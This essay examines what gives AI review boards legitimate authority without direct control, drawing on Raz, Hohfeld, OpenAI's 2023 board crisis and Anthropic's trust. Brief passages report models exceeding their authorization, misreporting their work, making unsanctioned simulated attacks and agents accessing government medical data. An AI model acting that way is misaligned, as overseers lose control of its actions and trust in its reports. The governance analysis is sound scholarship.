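# What gives an AI oversight board legitimate authority when it does not control the systems

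## What AI review boards are and what they can decide

An AI review board is a body that examines decisions to train, release or keep running frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) but does not operate those systems. Trusts, committees of company directors, advisory panels, government institutes and teams of outside evaluators can all do this work. Some can only advise the company, while at least one can halt a release. Even a board with that power depends on other people to carry out its decisions. The problem of legitimate authority is what could give those people a reason to do so even when they disagree with the board.

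### One release decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at not giving up, which was a reason to release it. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

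Several groups have some control over whether an AI system runs or is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that limit what a model can do and network barriers that cut a whole computing cluster off from the internet. The engineers who administer these controls can start a model, confine it or switch it off. Executives decide whether a product ships. Directors can replace the executives, and a committee of directors at the company's nonprofit parent can forbid a release.

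Outsiders can examine AI systems and publish what they find. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could not withdraw the model.

Press accounts credit the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the company and its researchers. They leave open whether the directors' committee took any part.

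### Control, power, authority and belief

Direct control is the practical ability to start, change, restrict or shut down an AI system. Decision power is a recognised ability to change what others must or may do, without touching the system. A committee that can forbid a release has decision power even if none of its members can log in to the system. An engineer who halts a training run against orders has direct control but no decision power.

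Legitimate authority is a justified claim that one's directives or judgments give others a reason to comply, beyond the merits of each case. Suppose a reviewer tells an executive that a model is unsafe and shows the test results. If the executive agrees because of the results, the reviewer's authority made no difference. It makes a difference if the executive reads the same results and still thinks the release is fine, but the reviewer's objection is itself a reason not to go ahead.

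Someone can have the power to make a decision without the legitimate authority to make it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI probably decided correctly about GPT-6.1 Astra but that the decision should not have been OpenAI's to make. Jackson cites OpenAI's record, including the weeks that seemingly passed before it told Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, but most of the argument would apply to any AI company. A company earns money by having the best model on the market, and its competitors may release theirs while it waits, so one good decision is poor evidence about the next. Jackson wants governments to assess the models and decide. A reader commented that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model because OpenAI had created it. The comment is roughly right about who held the power in September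 2026, but Jackson is arguing about who should hold it.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, justified or not, among the people concerned that a body has a right to its role. A company's staff may fully trust a committee that approves everything, and have no trust in a careful committee with a sound mandate. A staff survey could measure this trust but could not establish whether the committee deserved it.

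### Oversight and control

Regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management research and AI policy use the two words and proposes a distinction. It defines control as the operational measures, both technical and managerial, that act before or during deployment to prevent a failure. Oversight takes place at the level of policy and governance, after the event, or both, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

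The discussion of company boards starts from two older definitions. In 1981, Herman defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In 2000, Kanda described oversight as monitoring what others do and "not doing things directly".

A veto is hard to classify as either control or oversight. By Herman's wording, a committee that can terminate a release has control, at least over the company's conduct. Manheim and Homewood exclude governance measures from control, so under their scheme the same committee performs oversight. They concede that the classification depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system, and give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as an overseer outside an automated process or as one component of a larger process, without any change to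 the factory. For review boards, it helps to specify what the board can decide. A committee with a veto can block the company from releasing a model, but the engineers still run the model.

Their more consequential claim is that oversight can prevent harm only if somebody controls the system. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, may find a fault before release, but someone must then fix the fault or withhold the system. If nobody does, oversight is limited to accident reports, liability and corrections afterwards.

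Manheim and Homewood add that overseers must understand a system well enough to detect its failures and have time to act before harm occurs. Boards are therefore suited to slow decisions, such as whether to release a model, but are a poor safeguard against an agent that does damage in minutes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* is a conceptual review, so it does not count how many real committees meet these conditions. It does warn that unless a company backs its claims of oversight with public or externally reviewed documentation, outsiders cannot distinguish those claims from "performative safety-washing".

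### Five degrees of decision power

Boards without direct control can differ widely in their power over decisions. Five levels of power cover most of the range: advising privately, publishing findings, requiring decision-makers to follow the board's recommendations or explain why they didn't, appointing the decision-makers, and ordering a stop.

A board that advises privately gives its views to decision-makers, and no one has to make them public. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group works this way. OpenAI (2025) described it as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Leaders can reject a recommendation without announcing it. It is also unclear whether they must always ask for one, since OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

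Publishing its findings lets a board show its judgment to customers, regulators and courts, some of whom can apply pressure that the board cannot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four embedded evaluators, which are outside assessors who work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, plans two public reports. Reports are the only tool such a body has, so the right to edit them matters a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms from Apollo that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

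Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must either follow a board's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Meta, for example, responds publicly to policy recommendations from its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts. There may be no board with this kind of authority over decisions about frontier models.

An oversight body with appointment power chooses who makes a company's decisions but does not make them itself. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held this power over OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), since the restructuring of October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also works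 by choosing directors.

How much this power matters depends on who holds it. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the same people sat on both boards, with one exception. The terms required only that at least two of the nonprofit's directors be off the corporation's board within a year. For directors who sit on both boards, using the power would mean dismissing themselves. The coalition also noted that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This gives investors some means of removing a director who they think cares too much about the mission. These are an opponent's readings, but they rest on the terms of the deal, and the coalition still judged the outcome substantially better than OpenAI's first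 proposal.

Stop authority is the power to halt a defined action, such as a release or a training run. The OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has this power over releases. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee's power has become more explicit. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can now require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

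The Delaware terms mention halting releases but not halting training, although "mitigation measures" might include that. Part of the committee's remit is also apparently set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not made public, as Not For Private Gain noted, so outsiders cannot check the limits of the committee's power.

The five degrees rank formal power, but influence can follow a different order, since a widely read report may change more than an unused veto. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That evidence could be missing because the directors never objected to anything, or because the company fixed problems early, expecting them to object. In the second case, the nonprofit's power would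 have worked without any visible intervention. Only a record of what the directors asked for, and what the company changed in response, would show which explanation is right.

### Why legitimacy matters more without control

A review board depends on other people to carry out its decisions, whereas someone with direct control over a model can stop it even if colleagues think the decision wasn't theirs to make. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee forbids a release, the ban works only if executives accept it and pass it on, and engineers then keep the model off the company's servers. Any of them can delay, ask for clarification, or interpret the instruction narrowly, perhaps by deciding that it covers the public product but not a preview for selected customers. The board also relies on the same people for information. Under the 2024 arrangements, OpenAI's leadership briefed the committee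 on safety evaluations, and leaders who regarded the committee as an intruder could brief it badly without disobeying it.

A board can secure cooperation by threatening sanctions, but these tend to be slow: replacing directors or going to court takes weeks at best, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. The board can also persuade people on the merits, which works well when the evidence is plain. Persuasion is harder in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, where the fault came with a real improvement. It was harder there also because, as Jackson observed, the delay fell on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and led users to promise to switch to a competitor. When persuasion has failed and sanctions would come too late, the board needs people to comply because they accept that the decision is the board's to make.

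An AI review board that does not control the systems needs a justification for its authority because its orders often will not take effect without one. People who can impose their will also need a justification, arguably more than anyone, since they can do harm without it, but their lack of one does not stop their orders from taking effect.

Strictly, what moves people to comply is perceived legitimacy. A board could acquire that through eminent members and a good press office, with no sound claim behind it, and a company that wanted a harmless board would have every reason to help. So it matters what would make the claim sound. The proposed grounds are these:

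- Delegation: someone who held the power to decide has handed part of it to the board on stated terms.
- Merit: the board's members are better placed to judge the question correctly than the people whose decisions they review.
- Election: the people whom the decisions affect chose the board's members, or chose those who appointed them.
- Accountability: the board must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences.
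- Duties: somebody owes protection to the people at risk, and following the board's judgment is a way of meeting that obligation.

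## Whether a body can have authority without power

All five grounds apply only if a body without direct control can have authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of what authority is for, which he revised twenty years later. On his account, a review board could have authority over an AI company if the company would decide better by following the board than by relying on its own judgment. But Raz also thought that a political authority needs some hold on what people do, and a board that everyone ignores would not meet this condition.

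### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks how anyone could justify subjecting their will to someone else's. He called his account the service conception because it treats authority as a service that helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. It gives four tests of whether an AI company's executives should comply when a board forbids a release they think is fine.

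According to the dependence thesis, the board should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the company. An AI company has reason not to expose strangers to cyberattacks, whatever any board thinks, so the board can forbid a release on that ground. It can't forbid one to benefit a board member who has invested in a competitor. The company's reasons include its duties to people other than its shareholders, so a directive can satisfy the dependence thesis even if it costs the company a great deal of money.

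According to the normal justification thesis, which is the core of the theory, the normal way to show that a body has authority over someone is to show that they would act better on the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This compares two policies, so a board can pass the test and still be wrong about a particular model. Suppose that a company's executives would decide 15 out of 20 releases correctly by themselves, and that the board would decide 18 correctly. The executives would get 18 right if they always followed the board, but only 15 if they complied only when they already agreed. They would do better still by overriding the board in just the two cases where it errs, but they would have to identify those cases with the same judgment that would lead them to five wrong decisions.

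This leads to the pre-emption thesis, which says that a directive replaces some of the reasons for and against an action rather than adding one more to weigh. If the board has already considered the test results and the lost revenue, the executives shouldn't count them again. They can keep thinking that the board is wrong, and say so in public, as long as they don't release the model. But a directive doesn't replace every reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instructions displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the fact that a task is dangerous or immoral. Likewise, a directive from a board with a mandate to assess cyber risk doesn't displace a company's reasons to obey a court.

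The theory also leaves room for an exception for clear mistakes, which Raz distinguished from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which is a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. An error of several thousand may be detectable only by redoing the whole sum. Executives could therefore disregard a ban that cites the test results of a different model. But redoing the risk assessment and getting a different answer wouldn't justify disregarding a ban, since the board was there to spare them from relying on their own assessment.

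Raz's independence condition, stated in the 2006 article, limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse is a standard example of a decision that fails the condition, because the choice would lose much of its value if an expert made it. A decision to release a frontier model probably meets it, because a company has a weaker interest in self-determination than a person does and strangers bear much of the risk. The condition would be harder to satisfy if the board also wanted to choose the company's research topics.

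Raz added that people must be able to find out who has authority over them and what they have been told to do. They can't reliably improve their decisions by following a body if they can't know that it is reliable. This is a problem for boards that keep their mandate, reasoning and past decisions secret. Such a board might be right 18 times out of 20 without giving an engineer any grounds for believing that it is reliable.

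Raz conceded that many readers found the account implausible, and that it may well appear too thin. *The Role of Authority* objects that being able to play a role isn't enough to establish authority. A competitor's safety team might judge OpenAI's releases better than OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee does, but this wouldn't entitle the team to forbid them. Raz later stressed that passing the normal justification test doesn't guarantee authority. So the service conception can explain why a board with the last word on releases would be worth having, but something else has to explain why it should be this board.

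### Findings and directives

Many review bodies only report their findings and do not give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis is a theoretical judgment, and so was the UK AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. A ban on the model's release by OpenAI's committee would have been a directive.

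Ignoring a finding is a different mistake from ignoring a directive. A company that ignores a sound finding gets the facts wrong, and may be reckless if it never checked a serious warning. If it has better evidence that a finding is false, it does nothing wrong by rejecting it. But a company that ignores a legitimate directive does something wrong even if it turns out to be right about the model, because the decision belonged to someone else. Most theorists say that legitimate directives give *content-independent* reasons, meaning that the reason to comply depends on who issued the directive and how, not on what it requires.

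A finding also doesn't settle what to do. Evaluators might show that a model exceeds its authorization in 3% of tests, and the company might believe them. Whether 3% is too much depends on what the model would do in those cases, what good it would do in the others, and how much risk the company is entitled to impose on people who never agreed to it. The evaluators may not know more about these questions than the executives do.

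Some philosophers think authority over belief is closer to authority over action than this suggests. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014) discusses Linda Zagzebski's defence of a kind of authority over belief that parallels authority over action. On her view, if an executive has no training in AI evaluation, the evaluators' conclusion should replace the executive's reading of the data, rather than lead to a compromise between the two.

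Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher, treats political authorities as theoretical authorities about what people's duties are. She worries that practical authority makes no sense, because a rational person acts on the balance of reasons as they see it, and it is hard to see how someone else's order could change that balance. On this view, a board that says "do not release" is advising the company that it already has a duty not to release. A company that ignores the advice may be making a bad mistake, but it isn't disobeying anyone.

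Hurd's view fits an advisory panel well, but not a committee with a veto. Suppose a company's rules require a committee to approve every release, and the committee withholds approval. The executives now have a duty they didn't have the day before, even if they know more about the model than anyone on the committee. Hurd could say that the duty comes from the rules, and that the committee only triggers it. But the ability to trigger duties for other people is most of what a review board would want from practical authority.

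### What a board can hold without direct control

Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, argued in 1913 that lawyers used "right" to mean several different things, and that each corresponds to a different legal position for someone else. Four of his categories help specify what a review board has when it doesn't control the systems.

| Category | What the holder has | Example for a review board | The company's position |
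|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes the holder something | A claim to test results, or to a reasoned reply to its recommendations | It has a duty to provide them |
| Liberty | No duty to refrain from an action | A liberty to publish findings | It has no claim to the board's silence |
| Power | The ability to change what others must or may do | A power to forbid a release | It can acquire a new duty not to release |
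| Immunity | Protection from someone else's power | An immunity from dismissal by the company | It has no power to dismiss the board |

None of these positions requires direct control, and a board can have one of them without the others. Meta's Oversight Board has a claim to a public reply to its policy recommendations but no power to make Meta adopt them. Apollo Research has the liberty to publish its reports on OpenAI, except for confidential information. Some combinations are weak. If a board has a power to forbid releases but no claim to information, it has to rely on whatever the executives choose to show it. If it has a claim to information but no immunity from dismissal, the company can dismiss it when it asks for too much.

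Some theorists hold that legitimate authorities are owed non-interference but not obedience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this modest kind of authority may suit embedded evaluators. An evaluator with this standing couldn't order engineers to stop a training run, but the engineers would still do wrong if they deleted logs or coached the model for the tests. A duty not to interfere is easier to justify than a duty to obey because it doesn't require anyone to give up their own decision about the release.

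Hohfeld's categories describe positions that a contract or statute can create. They don't show that the board deserves those positions or that anyone will respect them.

### The argument that authority requires power

A sceptic could grant that a board has all four positions on paper and still deny that it has authority. The argument runs like this:

1. A body has authority over a question only if it settles what people do about that question.
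2. Only an effective body, meaning one whose decisions people generally carry out, settles what people do.
3. A body without power isn't effective.

It follows that a body without power has no authority.

The argument for the first premise starts from why people need authorities. Large groups face problems that require a common response, but their members disagree about what it should be, so someone has to choose for everybody. A ban on releasing a model is an extreme example, because it works only if almost everyone follows it. If half of a company's staff honour the ban while the other half prepare the launch, the model still comes out.

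Whether a body can have authority without power depends on what "authority" means. Robert Ladenson understood political authority as the justified issuing and enforcement of directives. If that is right, a body that can't enforce anything lacks authority by definition. Many other philosophers understand authority as a normative power to impose duties, and people can have duties that they neglect. A speed limit, for example, still applies on a road where most drivers exceed it. On this view, a board could determine what a company ought to do even if it couldn't make the company comply.

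Raz accepted something close to the sceptic's conclusion for political authorities. He wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* that there is a strong case for denying that any political authority is legitimate unless it also has *de facto* authority, which roughly means that people generally do what it says. He thought much of the justification for political authorities is that they coordinate people and get them out of situations where everyone does worse because each acts alone. A body that nobody follows can't do either, so nobody would act better by accepting its directives.

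But coordination is only one of the benefits Raz described. An authority may also know more than the people under it, or have a steadier will and less bias. Those advantages don't depend on how many people comply. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch could make better decisions by following a disinterested board, even if every other executive in the industry ignored theirs. So a board needs *de facto* authority most where its job is to get many people to act together, and less where its job is to correct one decision-maker's judgment. A review board has to both correct the chief executive's judgment and get hundreds of people to act on the correction.

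The third premise, that a body without power isn't effective, is the easiest to attack. On the common account, people obey a *de facto* authority at least partly because many of them, or an important group such as state officials, think it has a right to rule. This can happen without any threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Thomas Hobbes and John Austin disagreed. They thought *de facto* authority was simply the capacity to maintain order and secure obedience through commands backed by sanctions. If they were right, a board with no sanctions could never be effective, but courts look like a counterexample. Alexander Hamilton observed in 1788 that the judiciary controls neither the army nor the budget, and depends on the executive even to carry out its judgments. Courts are often effective anyway, because the people who do have force accept their rulings.

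Review boards are in a somewhat weaker position than courts. When someone loses a lawsuit, other people enforce the judgment, but the executives and engineers who have to carry out a board's ban on a release are usually the people whose plans it frustrates. The board therefore needs acceptance from those with the most reason to withhold it. Each person's willingness to comply may also depend on what they expect the others to do. An engineer who expects colleagues to hold back the model has a good reason to do the same, but one who expects the launch to go ahead may think that refusing would mean losing a job without preventing the release.

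Acceptance also doesn't prove that a body has a right to decide. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer who swings into a boardroom, makes a proposal and asks for objections. If the directors say nothing, they haven't consented, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to them. An outside group could lack standing in the same way, even if everyone at an AI company followed its warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that consent could create authority where none existed if someone made a clear proposal and people could object without fear. Even if that is right, a habit of following the group's warnings would not be enough to give it authority.

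Some people conclude that boards should have more formal power. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for example, demand a stop authority. But a stop authority is a power in Hohfeld's sense, an ability to change other people's rights and duties, so it too depends on people respecting it. OpenAI's board had a power that looked even stronger, the power to fire the chief executive. When the board used it in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days.

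### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company. It had six members, and neither investors nor employees could remove them. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch.

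Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Early on 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new research team. That day OpenAI's staff published a letter to the directors. The signatories wrote that unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men, they might leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. They included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

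Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed him, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new directors.

The board's legal power worked as designed. Altman stopped being chief executive, and two other people held the job in the following days. The staff didn't disobey an order, since employees were at liberty to resign and Microsoft was at liberty to hire them. The directors could change who led the company but had no power to make anyone work for the new leader. They also kept their immunity, in the sense that nobody removed them against their will. They could have refused to go, but they might then have been left governing a company with hardly any employees.

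The case is strong evidence against the idea that a body becomes effective once it has enough legal power. The board had the power to make the company's most important appointment, but could not make its choice last a week without the staff's acceptance. This fits the reply to the sceptic, on which effectiveness comes largely from acceptance. The case doesn't show that acceptance is enough by itself, since the staff also had practical leverage from a rich company's offer of jobs.

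The case also may not apply equally to decisions on individual models. Altman was popular with the staff, and the crisis put in doubt a planned sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many of them expected to sell shares. An order to delay a model would normally threaten much less, so employees might accept it from a board that they wouldn't allow to dismiss their chief executive. The directors also gave very little explanation. Shear wrote that the dismissal wasn't about any specific disagreement over safety, but the public reason remained a single phrase about candour. In Raz's terms, the staff had little evidence that they would do better by trusting the board's judgment than by trusting their own. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, though they would still have had a financial reason to oppose the dismissal.

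The case shows much less about whether the board was right. More than 700 signatures are good evidence of what the staff wanted, but most signatories hadn't seen how Altman dealt with the directors, which was what the board had complained about. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review that its new leadership had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Toner gave a less favourable account of Altman in May 2024, saying that he had withheld information from the board and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. One could accept Toner's account and still think the directors handled the dismissal badly.

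By 21 November the board could no longer coordinate OpenAI's staff, so on Raz's account it had lost whatever authority came from coordinating them, even if the dismissal was correct. This is awkward for the account, because it seems to imply that the people under a board's authority can destroy it by refusing to recognise it. But this applies only to authority that depends on being effective. A company that has promised to follow a board's decisions is still bound by that promise after breaking it.

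## Authority delegated by the company under review

A company's promise to follow a review board gives the board a claim to deference that a better-informed outsider lacks. Raz's account left it unclear why OpenAI should defer to its own Safety and Security Committee if a competitor's safety team has better judgment. One answer is that OpenAI delegated the decision to its own committee, not to the competitor's team.

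### The argument from the company's own rights

The argument has three steps:

1. Within the law, a company may decide whether to release its models.
2. Someone who may make a decision may transfer part of it to someone else.
3. So if a company gives a board the last word on releases, the board's say is as good as the company's own.

Delegated authority requires very little of the board itself. Even if its members knew less about AI than the executives, an engineer would have the same reason to follow the board's ban on a release as to follow one from the chief executive, because the company gave both of them authority over releases.

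Only someone who has the power to make a decision can delegate it to an oversight board. If the chief executive decides releases, a head of research cannot give an outside panel the final say over them. Company law also limits how far directors can delegate their own judgment, so the strongest grants of authority are in a company's charter, which binds the directors.

A bigger problem is that a company can't delegate authority it never had. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital never agreed to let the company decide how much risk the hospital should bear. The company had no authority to make the hospital accept that risk, so a board the company created has none either.

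This matters much more when a board approves a release than when it forbids one. A ban binds only the company and the people who work for it, and the company can agree to that on its own. Customers lose a product, but they usually had no right to it. But the company will want to cite an approval to outsiders, such as a hospital. A competent board's approval is some evidence that the model is safe, but it doesn't oblige the hospital to accept the risk, and it doesn't answer the hospital's complaint if the board was wrong. A company can therefore give a board the authority to stop the company, but not to license what the company does to others.

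### Agents and trustees

The company may also be able to withdraw the authority it delegated. Suppose a board forbids a release, and the executives then abolish the board and release the model. If the rules allow this, the board's ban lasts only as long as the executives accept it.

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), which is about the European Union, the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating. One is to save time and effort or to use someone else's expertise. The delegate is then an agent, who should do what the delegator wants. The other is to make a promise credible, and this is why someone might give up a decision in a way that is hard to reverse. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and then be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Since everyone can foresee the temptation, few people will believe the promise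 unless the government gives control of interest rates to an independent central bank.

Majone compared this kind of delegate to a trustee, who receives property from one person and must manage it for another's benefit. A trustee who always did what the original owner wanted would be useless, just as a central bank that cut rates whenever ministers asked would make their promise no more credible.

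An AI company's promise not to release unsafe models has the same weakness as the government's promise about inflation. In January, the company might say that it won't release any model that fails a certain cybersecurity test. By June, it might have spent heavily on a model that narrowly fails, and a competitor might have released something similar. A review board is supposed to apply the January rule, as a trustee would, rather than follow what the company wants in June, as an agent would. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can reasonably be an agent, since its job is to give leaders the advice they want to have, but a board that makes the final decision has to be a trustee.

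The drawback of independence is that the company can't easily correct a trustee's mistakes. Independence is also a matter of degree. Most governments could change their central bank's statute, but they would have to do it in public and persuade a legislature. A review board's independence depends on who would have to agree before the company could take back the board's powers, and whether anyone outside would find out in time to object.

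### Two panels that Google could end

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was supposed to meet four times that year. One member withdrew within days, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. This shows how easily a company can end a body that exists only because the company announced it, although Google was not escaping a verdict, since the council had never given one.

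DeepMind Health's review panel lasted longer. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, set up the panel in 2016, when its health division was processing the records of British hospital patients. The reviewers were unpaid outsiders led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. They could commission their own audits, and they published reports in 2017 and 2018. The second report raised concerns about the power Alphabet might gain over health services. In November 2018, Google announced that the health team would move into a new division, Google Health. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended.

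The reviewers lost their mandate when the company reorganised the business they reviewed, without anyone having to reject their findings or dismiss them for what they had written. There is no good evidence that Google moved the team to get rid of the reviewers. Still, a mandate that lapses when the company reorganises gives very weak protection, even if the reviewers are free to publish whatever they like. Neither panel had the power to stop anything, so they are better evidence of how companies end delegations than of how companies would treat a veto.

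### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to build something much closer to Majone's trustee. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose when decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has five seats for trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It has power over who sits on the company's board, but it doesn't review individual models.

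Anthropic filed a registration statement for a public sale of shares on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which divide the votes as follows:

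| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, which comes to 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
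| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust's share carries no right to profits and no vote on general matters. It also gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit pointed out. Trustees who wanted to dismiss him or stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a board vote. This could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it would be a slow way to stop a launch a few days away.

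Most accounts give the trust four of the board's seven seats, including The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the trust may not fully control the fourth seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, and the founders will probably control that committee. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than the filing, but it fits the filing's statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. It also fits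 a report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee.

If HeadTopics is right, the trust's majority depends partly on the people it is supposed to check. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, each side might have three directors, and the deciding vote would belong to someone acceptable to both. That could be a sensible way to choose a tie-breaker, but the trust would not control a majority.

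The trust can also weaken its own position by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported that a director resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. With one of the trust's four seats vacant, the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held the casting vote.

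Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the company. This is one of the stronger parts of the design, since a trustee who annoys the executives doesn't need them for reappointment. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed the trustees in July 2026 as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined them in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), apparently filling the fifth seat.

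The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In May 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Two of the trust's other choices, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than one for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The appointments support this reading, though experienced directors might be the right choice if the problem is standing up to a chief executive. There is no public example of the trust or its directors stopping something the founders wanted to do.

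### Who can change the trust

The trust's designers deliberately left a way to change it because the structure was an experiment and might go wrong. Their article, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust.

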